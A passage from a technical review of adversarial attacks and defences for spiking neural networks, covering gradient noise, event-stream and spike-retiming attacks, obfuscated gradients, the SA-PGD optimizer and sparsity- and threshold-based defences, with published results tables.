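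The attacker computes the gradient from one random draw of spikes, which can be a poor copy of the image. The appendix of *RSC-SNN* (2024), a study of random input encoding, gives the variance of a Poisson-encoded pixel of brightness $x$ at one step as $x(1-x)$. For a mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$), the average of the spikes over 16 steps has a standard deviation of 0.125, or about 32 brightness levels. This is about four times the largest change that an attack budget of 8/255 allows.

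In FGSM and PGD, the noise does harm when it reverses the gradient's sign. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.1 on average, but single draws scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scatter is normal, averaging over several independent draws has this effect:

| Draws averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 16% |
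| 100 | 0.05 | 2% |

Each draw requires a forward and a backward pass. Running the network for more time steps during the attack, as Bu and colleagues did, also reduces the noise.

Noise seems to be a particular problem for attacks that adapt to their own progress, such as Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size. Liu and colleagues attacked an 11-layer network trained on adversarial examples, using ten steps each of PGD and Auto-PGD. With direct encoding, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 14.60%, compared with 17.18% for PGD. They also trained a network whose encoder randomly rounds each pixel to a neighbouring multiple of one half. Against that network, Auto-PGD was much weaker than PGD, leaving an accuracy of 34.37% compared with 24.94%. When the spikes change at every iteration, the loss can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the attack, which probably causes Auto-PGD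 to choose poor step sizes.

Averaging removes the noise but not the error of the straight-through estimator. If $L(1)$ is the expected loss when a given entry is a spike and $L(0)$ the expected loss when it is not, the overall expected loss is $x L(1) + (1-x) L(0)$. Its exact derivative with respect to that entry's firing probability is

$$L(1) - L(0),$$

the effect of a whole flip. The expected loss is therefore a smooth function of the pixels, even though every neuron in the network has a hard threshold. In principle the attacker could estimate its gradient without any surrogate, by running the network with each entry on and off. But a 32-by-32 colour image has 49,152 entries over 16 steps, and each would need many draws. The straight-through estimator replaces the flips with a surrogate gradient, which is much cheaper and inherits the surrogate's errors.

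### Attacks on raw events

The software that collects camera events into grids is often part of the system under attack, so an attacker may be able to supply a list of events but not grid entries. *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yao, Zhao and Gu, 2024) therefore applied the Gumbel-Softmax to the event list itself.

A recording can have more than 10,000 timestamps, so optimizing every possible event is impractical. Yao and colleagues run targeted attacks and use only two groups of positions: those of the recording's own events, and those of the events in a second recording that belongs to the target class. Each position has three options, which are a negative event, a positive event and no event. At the start, the original events are present and the added positions are empty. Each iteration then works as follows:

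1. Draw several complete event lists from the current scores.
2. Run the network on each list, and stop if one of them produces the target class.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient for each list with the straight-through estimator and average the results.
4. Update the scores. The loss includes a penalty on changes to the original recording.

They attacked about 100 recordings per dataset on two networks. As a baseline, they adapted FGSM to events and gave it the same extra positions. The table gives targeted success rates in percent. The last column is for a version that feeds soft values to the network instead of making the hard choice.

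| Network | Dataset | FGSM | Gumbel-Softmax, real events | Gumbel-Softmax, soft values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | CIFAR10-DVS | 19.70 | 72.23 | 96.97 |
| 34 layers | DVS-Gesture | 15.56 | 86.67 | 100.00 |
| 34 layers | N-MNIST | 11.22 | 53.06 | 100.00 |
| 18 layers | CIFAR10-DVS | 16.90 | 64.79 | 88.73 |
| 18 layers | DVS-Gesture | 13.33 | 62.22 | 100.00 |
| 18 layers | N-MNIST | 13.27 | 78.57 | 100.00 |

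The attack nearly always succeeds with soft values, so the network's gradients were good enough to guide it. Most of the failures come from having to convert those values into real events. But a camera cannot produce soft values, so the last column does not measure a usable attack.

The perturbations are large, with added and removed events amounting to 15% to 19% of the final recording. Some of the added events may come from a real example of the target class. Those borrowed positions are not enough by themselves for the attack to succeed, since FGSM also used them and mostly failed.

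The Gumbel-Softmax method has no clear advantage on binary grids. The converter of Liang and colleagues succeeded more often in five of six comparisons, usually by a small margin. But the Gumbel-Softmax method can be used on a kind of input that the converter was not built for. *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work.

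### One pattern for many inputs

Raptis and Stratigopoulos attack recordings from N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture, and they are the first to demonstrate such an attack on sound, using spoken digits. They also generate a universal patch, a single spike pattern that an attacker can insert into many inputs.

Continuous variables are well suited to making one patch that works across many recordings. The attacker adds up the loss over recordings that all contain the same patch, and updates one shared set of variables. The finished patch can be used without gradients or access to the network. Flip-by-flip methods are harder to adapt, because a flip that helps in one recording may be useless or impossible in another. Büchel and colleagues had earlier made input-independent patches for event data that push the network towards a chosen class.

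### Moving spikes in time

*Time Is All It Takes* uses continuous variables for a more restricted attack. The attacker can only move spikes to other time steps, not add or remove them. Each spike keeps its pixel and polarity, and each time slot at a given pixel and polarity can hold only one spike. On integer grids, all the events counted in one entry move together. The number of events at each pixel stays the same, so a defender who only monitors event counts will not notice the attack.

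The attack has three budgets, which limit the largest shift of any spike, the sum of all shifts, and the number of spikes moved. If an attacker moves three spikes by 1, 1 and 3 steps, these values are 3, 5 and 3.

Each spike has a score for every time step it can move to, including its current one, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The attack uses these probabilities differently in the forward and backward passes.

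In the backward pass, a soft shift spreads each spike over time according to its shift probabilities. If a spike at step 4 has a probability of 0.2 of moving to step 3, 0.5 of staying and 0.3 of moving to step 5, the soft input contains 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at steps 3, 4 and 5. These values depend smoothly on the scores.

In the forward pass, a strict placement produces a legal recording. It sorts all possible moves by probability and goes down the list once, accepting each move if the slot is free and the move fits the budget. Spikes without an accepted move stay where they are. In the example, the spike stays at step 4.

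A straight-through estimator joins the two. If $\hat x$ is the strict input and $\tilde x$ the soft one, the network receives

$$x = \hat x + \bigl(\tilde x - \operatorname{stopgrad}(\tilde x)\bigr),$$

where stopgrad marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. The bracket is always zero, so the network sees only the strict input, but the derivative is that of the soft one.

Let $G[t]$ be the input gradient at the spike's pixel and polarity, and $\pi_t$ the probability of moving to step $t$. For a single spike on a binary grid, the gradient for the score of step $t$ is then

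$$\pi_t\Bigl(G[t] - \sum_u \pi_u\, G[u]\Bigr).$$

The score for step $t$ rises if a spike there would increase the loss more than the average over the spike's possible positions. Suppose $G$ is −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 at steps 3, 4 and 5. The average is 0.19, so the gradients for the three scores are about −0.08, −0.05 and 0.12. The attack uses only their signs and a step size of 1, so the first two scores fall by 1 and the third rises by 1. The probability of step 5 rises from 0.30 to 0.76, and the next strict placement moves the spike there if the slot is free.

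The loss also has one penalty for soft shifts that put more than one spike in a slot and another for exceeding the total-shift or spike-count budget. These penalties keep the soft input close to one that the strict placement can reproduce.

### How well retiming works

The table shows the range of success rates, in percent, across three networks per dataset for untargeted attacks on binary grids with ten time bins.

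| Dataset | Every spike may move by one bin | Limit on the total shift | Limit on the number of spikes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 98.9–100 | 94.7–100 (1,000 bins) | 98.5–100 (400 spikes) |
| DVS-Gesture | 92.1–98.9 | 98.4–99.6 (8,000 bins) | 98.5–99.2 (4,000 spikes) |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100 | 97–100 (8,000 bins) | 73–100 (4,000 spikes) |

A shift of one bin is a tenth of the recording, and under this budget the attacker can move all the spikes. The limit on moved spikes is stricter, since 4,000 spikes are only 2.45% of the total on DVS-Gesture.

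The attack's success depends heavily on bin size. When the researchers divided DVS-Gesture recordings into 40 bins instead of ten, the success rate on one network fell from 98.5% to 29.1% with a budget of 8,000 bins of total shift, and from 98.9% to 13.3% with a budget of 4,000 moved spikes. Finer binning keeps more spikes separate, so the same budget covers a smaller share of them, and shifting a spike by one bin moves it less in time.

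On the same network with ten bins, the researchers also removed parts of the attack:

| Version | Binary grid, total shift 8,000 | Integer grid, total shift 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| full attack | 98.5 | 79.1 |
| soft input in both passes while optimizing | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| no penalty for exceeding the budget | 76.6 | 42.4 |
| no penalty for crowded slots | 98.5 | 77.2 |

Without strict placement in the forward pass, the attack finds soft inputs that work but lose some of their effect when converted to real spikes. Yao and colleagues saw a similar drop. The budget penalty matters even more here, presumably because without it many long moves score highly and strict placement then has to reject them.

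Forcing the network to output a specific wrong class is much harder than causing any error. When the target was always class 0, the success rate with one-bin shifts on this network fell from 96.4% to 26.8%. Retiming is also weaker than adding and removing spikes on CIFAR10-DVS. With 2,000 changes, retiming fooled an 18-layer network on 42% of recordings, compared with 91% for the Sparse Dynamic Attack, which adds and removes spikes.

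### Why timing matters after all

These results can be reconciled with the shuffling test of Bu and colleagues, in which random spike order lowered a CIFAR10-DVS network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Shuffling rearranged each neuron's output at random, while retiming picks the most harmful arrangement of the input, and a network can tolerate almost every reordering but still fail on a few.

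Retiming can also change firing rates inside the network. Two input spikes that arrive together may make a neuron fire, while the same spikes one step apart may not, because some of the charge from the first leaks away before the second arrives. A successful retiming attack therefore does not show that the network stores information in the order of its spikes.

ANNs share this weakness. *Time Is All It Takes* optimized the same attack against three SNNs and three ANNs of matching designs, using binary N-MNIST recordings. With a total shift of 500 bins, the attack succeeded on 28% to 51% of inputs for the SNNs and 93% to 97% for the ANNs. The paper concludes that retiming works better against SNNs, but only some of its tests support this, such as one that required the attack to meet all three budgets at once.

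### Integer grids and adversarial training

Networks that receive event counts are harder to fool by retiming events. On the DVS-Gesture network from the ablation, one-bin shifts succeeded on 96.4% of recordings with binary grids and 65.9% with integer grids. With a total shift of 8,000 bins, the rates were 98.5% with binary grids and 55.0% with integer grids.

*Time Is All It Takes* explains this by arguing that counts vary more than 0s and 1s, so the summed inputs to the first layer have a larger spread. Normalization divides by this spread, so a shift of a given size has less effect. However, the argument compares changes of equal size, and moving a packet of ten events changes the input more than moving a single spike. It also assumes that counts change gradually from one bin to the next.

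The researchers then trained this network on retimed recordings. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks trained against a total shift of 8,000 bins. The accuracy of undefended networks under attack is calculated from the success rates above.

| Grid | Training | No attack | One-bin shifts | Total shift of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | ordinary | 95.14 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Binary | on retimed recordings | 48.26 | 9.37 | 6.25 |
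| Integer | ordinary | 94.79 | 32.3 | 42.7 |
| Integer | on retimed recordings | 68.75 | 40.62 | 54.51 |

On the integer grid, the network lost 26 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 8 to 12 points under attack. On the binary grid, it lost 47 points and gained 5 or 6. Training against the other two budgets reduced ordinary accuracy on binary grids further, to about 23%.

### The surrogate inside the network

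All these attacks change how the gradient reaches the spikes, but they still need an input gradient from the network. For any variable $a$ behind the soft input $\tilde x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_{j,t} G_j[t]\,\frac{\partial \tilde x_j[t]}{\partial a},$$

and $G_j[t]$ still comes from backpropagation with a surrogate. If it is zero everywhere, the classification loss cannot move any variable. Retiming also needs $G$ to vary between time steps, which rules out the rate-based gradients.

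Random draws can help an attack escape a zero-gradient region. Each Gumbel-Softmax draw gives the network a slightly different input, and some of these inputs may bring neurons back inside the surrogate's window. The restricted spike flipper works the same way but chooses its flips blindly, whereas the Gumbel-Softmax draws follow probabilities that the attack has already learned.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos did not encounter the extreme vanishing gradients that Liang and colleagues reported in 2020. They used SLAYER, a framework for training SNNs, and several of its features could explain the difference. Its usual surrogate is an exponential, which becomes small far from the threshold but never reaches zero, whereas the rectangular surrogate Liang and colleagues used is zero beyond a cutoff. SLAYER also models the effect of an incoming spike as a smooth pulse lasting many time steps, so the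 gradient can propagate further back in time than with a leak factor of 0.3. SLAYER networks are also often trained to produce a target number of spikes for every class, including a few for the wrong classes, which may keep the output neurons active and closer to the threshold.

The first explanation would make the difference less impressive than it sounds. With an exponential surrogate, the number of all-zero gradients would be near zero even if the gradients were tiny or pointed the wrong way. Tiny gradients don't harm an attack that uses only their signs, such as retiming, but they can stall one that scales its steps by the gradient, such as Yao and colleagues' attack.

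## Whether a failed attack shows that a spiking network is robust

Researchers usually measure a network's robustness by attacking it and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. When an attack fails on an image, they treat the image as safe. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The attack changed the input in the direction that its gradient indicated.
2. That direction raises the network's loss.
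3. The search ran long enough to raise the loss as far as it could.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that no adversarial example lies within the budget does not strictly follow, because the search may stop at a local peak of the loss while a higher one exists nearby. For ANNs, experiments by Mądry and colleagues with 100,000 starting points suggest that this rarely matters. For SNNs, the second premise is the weak point, because the attacker follows a surrogate gradient instead of the true one.

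### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how the second premise fails in ANNs. A network has obfuscated gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradient does not lead an attacker to them. The paper attributes this to operations without a usable derivative, randomness, or gradients that vanish or explode. ANNs usually have these features because someone added them as a defence, but an SNN with Poisson encoding has all of them without any added defence.

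The supplement to *MPD-SGR* lists five warning signs, taken from earlier work:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- A larger budget does not make the attack stronger.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.

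Two results from earlier sections fit this list. On the ImageNet transformer, RGA did worse with PGD than with a single step. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded four times as often as PGD with PDSG.

The list is good at catching badly wrong gradients. But an attack whose gradient is right for most pixels can pass every test, because more steps and a larger budget still help it. It can still miss many adversarial examples.

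### Comparing spiking and conventional networks

Liang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that SNNs are more robust than ANNs. They built ANNs with the same layers as their SNNs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked the ANNs with BIM and the SNNs with their own spike-based method. Success rates were high for both, but the attacks on SNNs needed larger perturbations.

The size of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An imprecise attack can find a larger perturbation than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The attack on SNNs was less precise than BIM in at least one respect, because it changed images by flipping spikes, which alters pixels in coarse steps. It also flipped spikes at random when the gradient vanished. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the larger perturbations were due to the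 networks or the attack.

Liang and colleagues also gave each network the adversarial examples made for the other. Those made on ANNs fooled the SNNs less than 12% of the time. This result is useful if an attacker has only an ANN to work with, but we can infer little from it about how many adversarial examples the SNN itself has.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) studied such transfer on a larger scale in *Attacking the Spike*, using 19 models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models included SNNs and two kinds of ANN, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Few adversarial examples transferred between the SNNs and the other models in either direction. If low transfer were a sign of robustness, it would be a sign that the ANNs were robust too.

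Networks can share adversarial examples even when attacks on one rarely transfer to the other. Xu and colleagues built an attack that combines gradients from several models and adjusts its mixture of surrogates as it runs. Against pairs of an SNN and a vision transformer, it was up to 91.4% more effective than conventional white-box attacks such as Auto-PGD. Many inputs therefore fool both networks, but attacks on a single model rarely find them.

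Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons why SNNs might be more robust. Their binary activations resemble those of quantized ANNs, which can resist some attacks, and their leak and threshold filter out weak noise. The second reason applies better to random noise than to an attack. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* that an 11-layer SNN tolerated large random changes to CIFAR images but made many errors after small FGSM changes. FGSM is more damaging because the effects of its changes add up instead of mostly canceling out, as those of random changes do.

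Comparisons between SNNs and ANNs also depend on the attack. Bu and colleagues found that their SNNs were as robust as a matching ANN under STBP, but not under RGA. Xu and colleagues found that an attack's success against SNNs depends heavily on the surrogate gradient, even when the networks were trained on adversarial examples.

### An optimizer for inaccurate gradients

A better surrogate helps with the second premise, but an attack can also fail because it stops too early or takes poor steps. Wang and colleagues found that, even with their adaptive surrogate, ASSG, PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged on robust SNNs after hundreds of iterations. They infer that the loss is very uneven and that the gradients are still inaccurate. Their optimizer, Stable Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (SA-PGD), uses past gradients to smooth the errors.

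Let $g_k$ be the input gradient at iteration $k$. SA-PGD then works as follows, with all operations applied to each pixel value separately:

1. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add it to half of the previous running total:
$$m_k = 0.5\,m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1}$$
2. Keep a second running total of the squared gradients, which records how large they have been regardless of sign:
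$$v_k = 0.8\,v_{k-1} + \frac{g_k^2}{\|g_k^2\|_1}$$
3. Divide the first total by the square root of the second, multiply by the step size $\eta_k$, and limit the result to at most $\eta_k$ in either direction:
$$t_k = \operatorname{clip}\left(\eta_k\,\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}},\, -\eta_k,\, \eta_k\right)$$
4. Add $t_k$ to the input and project the result back into the budget.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The step size follows Auto-PGD's rule and shrinks when the loss stops rising fast enough.

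Suppose two pixels always have gradients of the same size, but one gradient keeps its sign while the other switches sign at every iteration. If each normalized gradient has a size of 1, the first pixel's running total approaches 2, while the second's alternates between about 0.67 and −0.67. Because their totals of squared gradients are the same, the first pixel moves three times as far per step as the second before clipping. PGD would move both by the full step every time, although the second gradient is probably mostly error.

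Apart from the clipping, the first three steps resemble Adam, a common optimizer for training networks. To test the clipping, Wang and colleagues compared SA-PGD with an attack based on Adam. The Adam attack beat Auto-PGD in short runs but fell behind it in longer ones. SA-PGD had the highest success rate at every length tested. All the attacks' success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations.

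### What longer attacks found

Wang and colleagues attacked SNNs that had been trained on adversarial examples from five-step PGD. Training and attack used the same budget of 8/255, but the attack ran for 100 iterations. The CIFAR networks had 19 layers and four time steps, and the CIFAR10-DVS network had nine layers and eight time steps. Some training methods added a penalty. Weight regularization limits how much each layer can amplify a change, and sparsity regularization penalizes dense input gradients. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training.

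The table gives attack success rates in percent, except for the accuracy column.

| Data | Training | Accuracy without attack | STBP, Auto-PGD | HART, SA-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 78.69 | 75.38 | 79.49 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | + weight regularization | 80.03 | 70.81 | 75.66 | 81.49 | 86.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | + sparsity regularization | 77.93 | 60.82 | 67.71 | 73.76 | 77.00 |
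| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.06 | 66.27 | 72.47 | 75.91 | 79.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 51.90 | 88.22 | 90.80 | 91.60 | 93.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | + sparsity regularization | 52.11 | 82.84 | 85.76 | 86.18 | 87.68 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | adversarial training | 79.70 | 36.10 | 34.80 | 47.00 | 49.10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | + sparsity regularization | 79.40 | 36.30 | 34.60 | 42.50 | 43.60 |

In the first row, replacing the training surrogate with ASSG raises the attack success rate by 8.7 percentage points, and replacing Auto-PGD with SA-PGD adds another 4.4. SA-PGD does not help STBP, whose success rate with it on the same network is 75.11%. Smoothing over iterations can remove gradient errors that change from one step to the next, but not errors that stay the same at every step.

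Wang and colleagues do not define their success rate, but it appears to be the share of all test inputs that the network misclassifies under attack, or 100% minus its accuracy. All 48 rates in their main comparison on CIFAR10-DVS are multiples of 0.1%. This is expected if they divided by a test set of 1,000 recordings, but very unlikely if they counted only the 797 or so that the network classified correctly.

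On that reading, the CIFAR-10 network keeps 24.62% accuracy under the standard attack, STBP with Auto-PGD, and 11.56% under the stronger attack, ASSG with SA-PGD. The standard attack therefore makes the network look about twice as robust as the stronger one does.

The rates also include ordinary errors, which make the difference look smaller. The CIFAR10-DVS network misclassifies 20.3% of recordings without any attack. Among the recordings it classifies correctly, the success rate rises from about 20% to 36%, assuming that an attack never corrects an error.

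### When a weak attack reverses the ranking

Overestimating every network by the same amount would still leave a fair comparison between them. But the error varies with the type of neuron. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different neurons and attacked each with SA-PGD:

| Neuron | HART | STBP | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 79.49 | 75.11 | 88.44 |
| integrate-and-fire, no leak | 65.22 | 76.54 | 90.47 |
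| parallel spiking neuron | 43.43 | 78.62 | 98.56 |

The network of parallel spiking neurons appears by far the most robust of the three under HART, with 56.57% accuracy. Under ASSG, its accuracy is only 1.44%, the lowest of the three. Wang and colleagues call this false robustness.

Comparing networks of different depths can also mislead. On CIFAR-10, STBP with Auto-PGD succeeded on 75.38% of images for a 19-layer network and 72.79% for a 43-layer one, so the deeper network looked slightly more robust. ASSG with SA-PGD reversed that order, succeeding on 88.44% of images for the 19-layer network and 91.43% for the 43-layer one. On CIFAR-100, however, both attacks had lower success rates on the deeper network.

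Adversarial training may produce misleading gradients. The training attack uses STBP, so a network can lower its loss either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for STBP to find. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate are far from the strongest attack and severely weaken the training, but they do not test whether the training produces misleading gradients in this way.

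The comparison also contradicts two earlier papers, in which RGA and PDSG each outperformed STBP in most tests. In the comparison, Auto-PGD attacks on the 19-layer CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 63.94% of images with RGA, 69.31% with PDSG and 75.38% with STBP. Wang and colleagues think their results are more reliable because the earlier papers used ten or fewer iterations, and a method that raises the loss quickly at first may not raise it furthest.

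Different neuron models do not seem to explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the earlier papers' LIF variant, and RGA and PDSG still ranked below HART, STBP and ASSG, last among the methods that backpropagate in some form through individual neurons. But the STBP baseline may differ between the papers, and a poor training surrogate would make any competing method look good.

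With Poisson encoding, ASSG loses its advantage. Each attack took 50 iterations and averaged the gradient over ten random draws per iteration. With SA-PGD, HART succeeded on 63.60% of CIFAR-10 images, ASSG on 62.84% and STBP on 60.64%. Similar results from different gradients could mean that the attacks are close to the highest success rate possible against this network, or that the same noise limits them all. Rerunning them with many more draws would help distinguish between these explanations.

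### Defences based on sparse gradients

Several defences train SNNs to have fewer or smaller input gradients. This may make the network more robust by making its output less sensitive to changes in the input. But attacks may also fail only because they no longer have useful gradients to follow, in which case the network is no more robust than before.

Liu and colleagues compare the harm done by random and adversarial changes. Let $f_y$ be the probability of the correct class relative to its strongest competitor. They define random vulnerability, $\rho_{\text{rand}}$, as the average squared change in $f_y$ under random perturbations, and adversarial vulnerability, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, as the largest possible squared change. Their theorem states that for a small budget

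$$3 \le \frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{rand}}} \le 3\,\|\nabla_x f_y\|_0,$$

where $\|\nabla_x f_y\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in the gradient.

A linear function shows where the numbers come from. If pixel $i$ has gradient $g_i$ and can change by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A uniform random change between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a mean square of $\epsilon^2/3$, so the average squared effect is $\epsilon^2\sum_i g_i^2/3$. The ratio is then

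$$\frac{3\left(\sum_i |g_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

A gradient-sign attack has less advantage over random noise when the gradients are sparse. The advantage can be measured by squaring the change in loss that the attack causes and dividing by the mean squared change from uniform random noise with the same limit on each input value. To first order, this ratio is 3 when only one input value has a non-zero gradient, and 9,216 when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image have gradients of equal size.

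The theorem assumes an SNN made differentiable by surrogate gradients, but the output of a real SNN with direct encoding changes in steps. If the perturbation budget is small enough, no neuron changes its spikes, so both vulnerabilities are zero and their ratio is undefined. With a budget of 8/255, many neurons may cross their thresholds, and the surrogate does not determine exactly which ones. The theorem therefore applies to a smooth substitute and gives no guarantee for the network that classifies the images.

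Liu and colleagues also offer an intuition that sounds much like gradient obfuscation. They write that each input would ideally sit in a local minimum, where following the gradient does not help an attacker. Adversarial examples could still exist beyond the edge of that minimum.

The training method is better than this argument suggests. Counting non-zero gradients is hard to optimize, so Liu and colleagues penalize the sum of their absolute values instead. They estimate that sum by changing the image slightly and running the network again:

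$$\lambda\left|\frac{f_y(x+h\,d)-f_y(x)}{h}\right|, \qquad d = \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x f_y).$$

Although the direction $d$ comes from the surrogate, the difference is computed from two forward passes with real spikes, so training discourages real changes in the output, at least in the direction that an FGSM attack would take.

They tested the method with an ensemble of attacks that combined STBP and RGA with various surrogates, and counted an image as fooled if any attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a 16-layer network had these accuracies, in percent:

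| Training | No attack | 50 steps of PGD | 10 steps of Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| sparsity regularization | 86.57 | 11.70 | 8.25 |
| adversarial training | 90.97 | 14.62 | 9.13 |
| both | 85.63 | 36.74 | 29.03 |

Testing a network with random noise does not depend on gradients. When the noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.1, regularization alone raised accuracy from 67.47% to 86.33%, so the network did become less sensitive to some changes. But an attacker searches for harmful changes, which random noise rarely produces.

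The later attacks by Wang and colleagues are a harder test. On CIFAR-10, sparsity regularization improved accuracy under attack over plain adversarial training by 14.6 percentage points when they used STBP with Auto-PGD, and by 11.4 points when they used ASSG with SA-PGD. The regularized network was weaker than it appeared under the first attack, but it kept most of its advantage. On CIFAR-100 the advantage was about 5.5 points under both attacks. On CIFAR10-DVS the defence showed no benefit under STBP but gained 5.5 points under ASSG, so a weak attack can also hide a real improvement.

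### Keeping potentials away from the threshold

*MPD-SGR* makes input gradients smaller by changing the distribution of membrane potentials. It starts with a bound on how much a perturbation $\delta$ can change the loss:

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \le \sum_i |\delta_i\,\nabla_{x_i} L(x)| + r(\delta,x)$$

The remainder $r$ is whatever a straight-line approximation misses. The paper then uses the chain rule to write the gradient as a product of leak factors, weights and surrogate slopes, and tries to reduce the slopes. With a true derivative, the first term would be zero almost everywhere, and the remainder would contain the whole effect of an attack. Using a surrogate in the first term does not make the remainder small, so the bound no longer limits the real change in loss.

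In practice, the method penalizes the share of potentials inside the surrogate's window. If the distance of the potentials from the threshold is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the window extends $\gamma$ on either side, this share is

$$\Omega = \Phi\bigl((\gamma-\mu)/\sigma\bigr) - \Phi\bigl((-\gamma-\mu)/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

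Training can reduce $\Omega$ without making a layer harder to disturb. For example, if the potentials are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 1, and the window runs from 0 to 2, about 48% of neurons are inside the window. A change in the input that raises every potential by 0.1 makes another 2.5% of the neurons fire. Tripling all the incoming weights spreads out the potentials and leaves only 25% of neurons in the window, so the gradient has fewer paths through the layer. But the same change in the input now raises every potential by 0.3, which makes another 3.8% of the neurons fire.

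This example does not show that MPD-SGR works that way. The paper reports that training both widened the distribution and lowered its mean, and a lower mean can move neurons safely below the threshold. The share inside the window is not enough to tell these cases apart.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* uses a related approach called threshold guarding. It penalizes potentials that come within a set distance of the threshold and adds random noise to every neuron's potential. The first of its two theoretical bounds assumes that the network is continuously differentiable, which an ordinary SNN is not, so the bound has the same gap.

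*MPD-SGR* also derives the second bound, which is meant to avoid surrogates. It divides the inputs into regions where every neuron keeps the same spike pattern, and treats the network as a linear map plus a constant in each region. It then bounds the output change by the steepest of these maps. This reasoning works for ANNs whose output is continuous. But in an SNN, fixing all the spikes also fixes the output, so every map has a slope of zero and the bound is zero. The output changes only when the input crosses into another region, and the bound leaves out those jumps.

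The noise gives firmer grounds for expecting threshold guarding to improve robustness, because it makes each neuron's probability of firing a smooth function of its potential, and more noise makes neurons near the threshold less sensitive to small changes. The noise also makes the attacker's gradients random, so a fair test has to average over enough draws of the noise.

The results depend heavily on how long the attack runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 16-layer network under a budget of 8/255. Multi-targeted PGD targets several wrong classes, and the attack on the noisy network averages over three draws.

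| Data and attack | Training | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | adversarial training | 21.15 | 17.45 | 14.41 | 12.93 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | + threshold guarding | 42.52 | 35.01 | 24.76 | 20.11 |
| CIFAR-100, multi-targeted PGD | + sparsity regularization | 16.88 | 13.67 | 9.52 | 7.33 |
| CIFAR-100, multi-targeted PGD | + threshold guarding | 21.23 | 16.35 | 10.58 | 7.40 |

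On CIFAR-10, threshold guarding appears to double accuracy after seven attack steps, a lead of 21 points. After 40 steps, the lead is 7 points and accuracy is still falling. On CIFAR-100, its lead over sparsity regularization falls from 4.4 points to less than 0.1.

The researchers tested the two parts of the method separately on an 11-layer CIFAR-100 network. Adding only the penalty to regularized adversarial training raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2%, but lowered accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Keeping potentials away from the threshold therefore helped against a single-step attack but not against a longer one. Adding only the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 6.9% to 9.1%, though part of this gain may come from noisier gradients.

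*MPD-SGR* ran its main iterative attacks for only seven steps. In those tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the paper's penalty and adversarial examples kept 33.38% accuracy under PGD, compared with 28.63% for sparsity regularization. The paper also plots longer attacks and finds none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation, but some of its evidence is weak. Its "non-gradient" attacks are random noise, which is not chosen to exploit a weakness in the network. Its black-box attacks come from a substitute network trained without the new penalty, which may differ too much from the defended network for adversarial examples to transfer well. Wang and colleagues did not use ASSG to test MPD-SGR or threshold guarding.

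### Robustness without a defence

The most surprising result of this kind is in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, where a 50-layer network without adversarial training or any other defence kept 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. In an earlier paper, a 16-layer network with regularized adversarial training kept 22.71%. Without an attack, though, the undefended network reached only 73.34%, compared with 92.69% for the adversarially trained one.

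The paper attributes the robustness to sparse gradients. It tests this by replacing max pooling, which passes a gradient only to the largest value in each patch, with average pooling, which passes one to every value. In an 18-layer network, the change made gradients denser, raised accuracy without an attack from 73.78% to 75.76%, and lowered accuracy under PGD from 34.33% to 25.72%.

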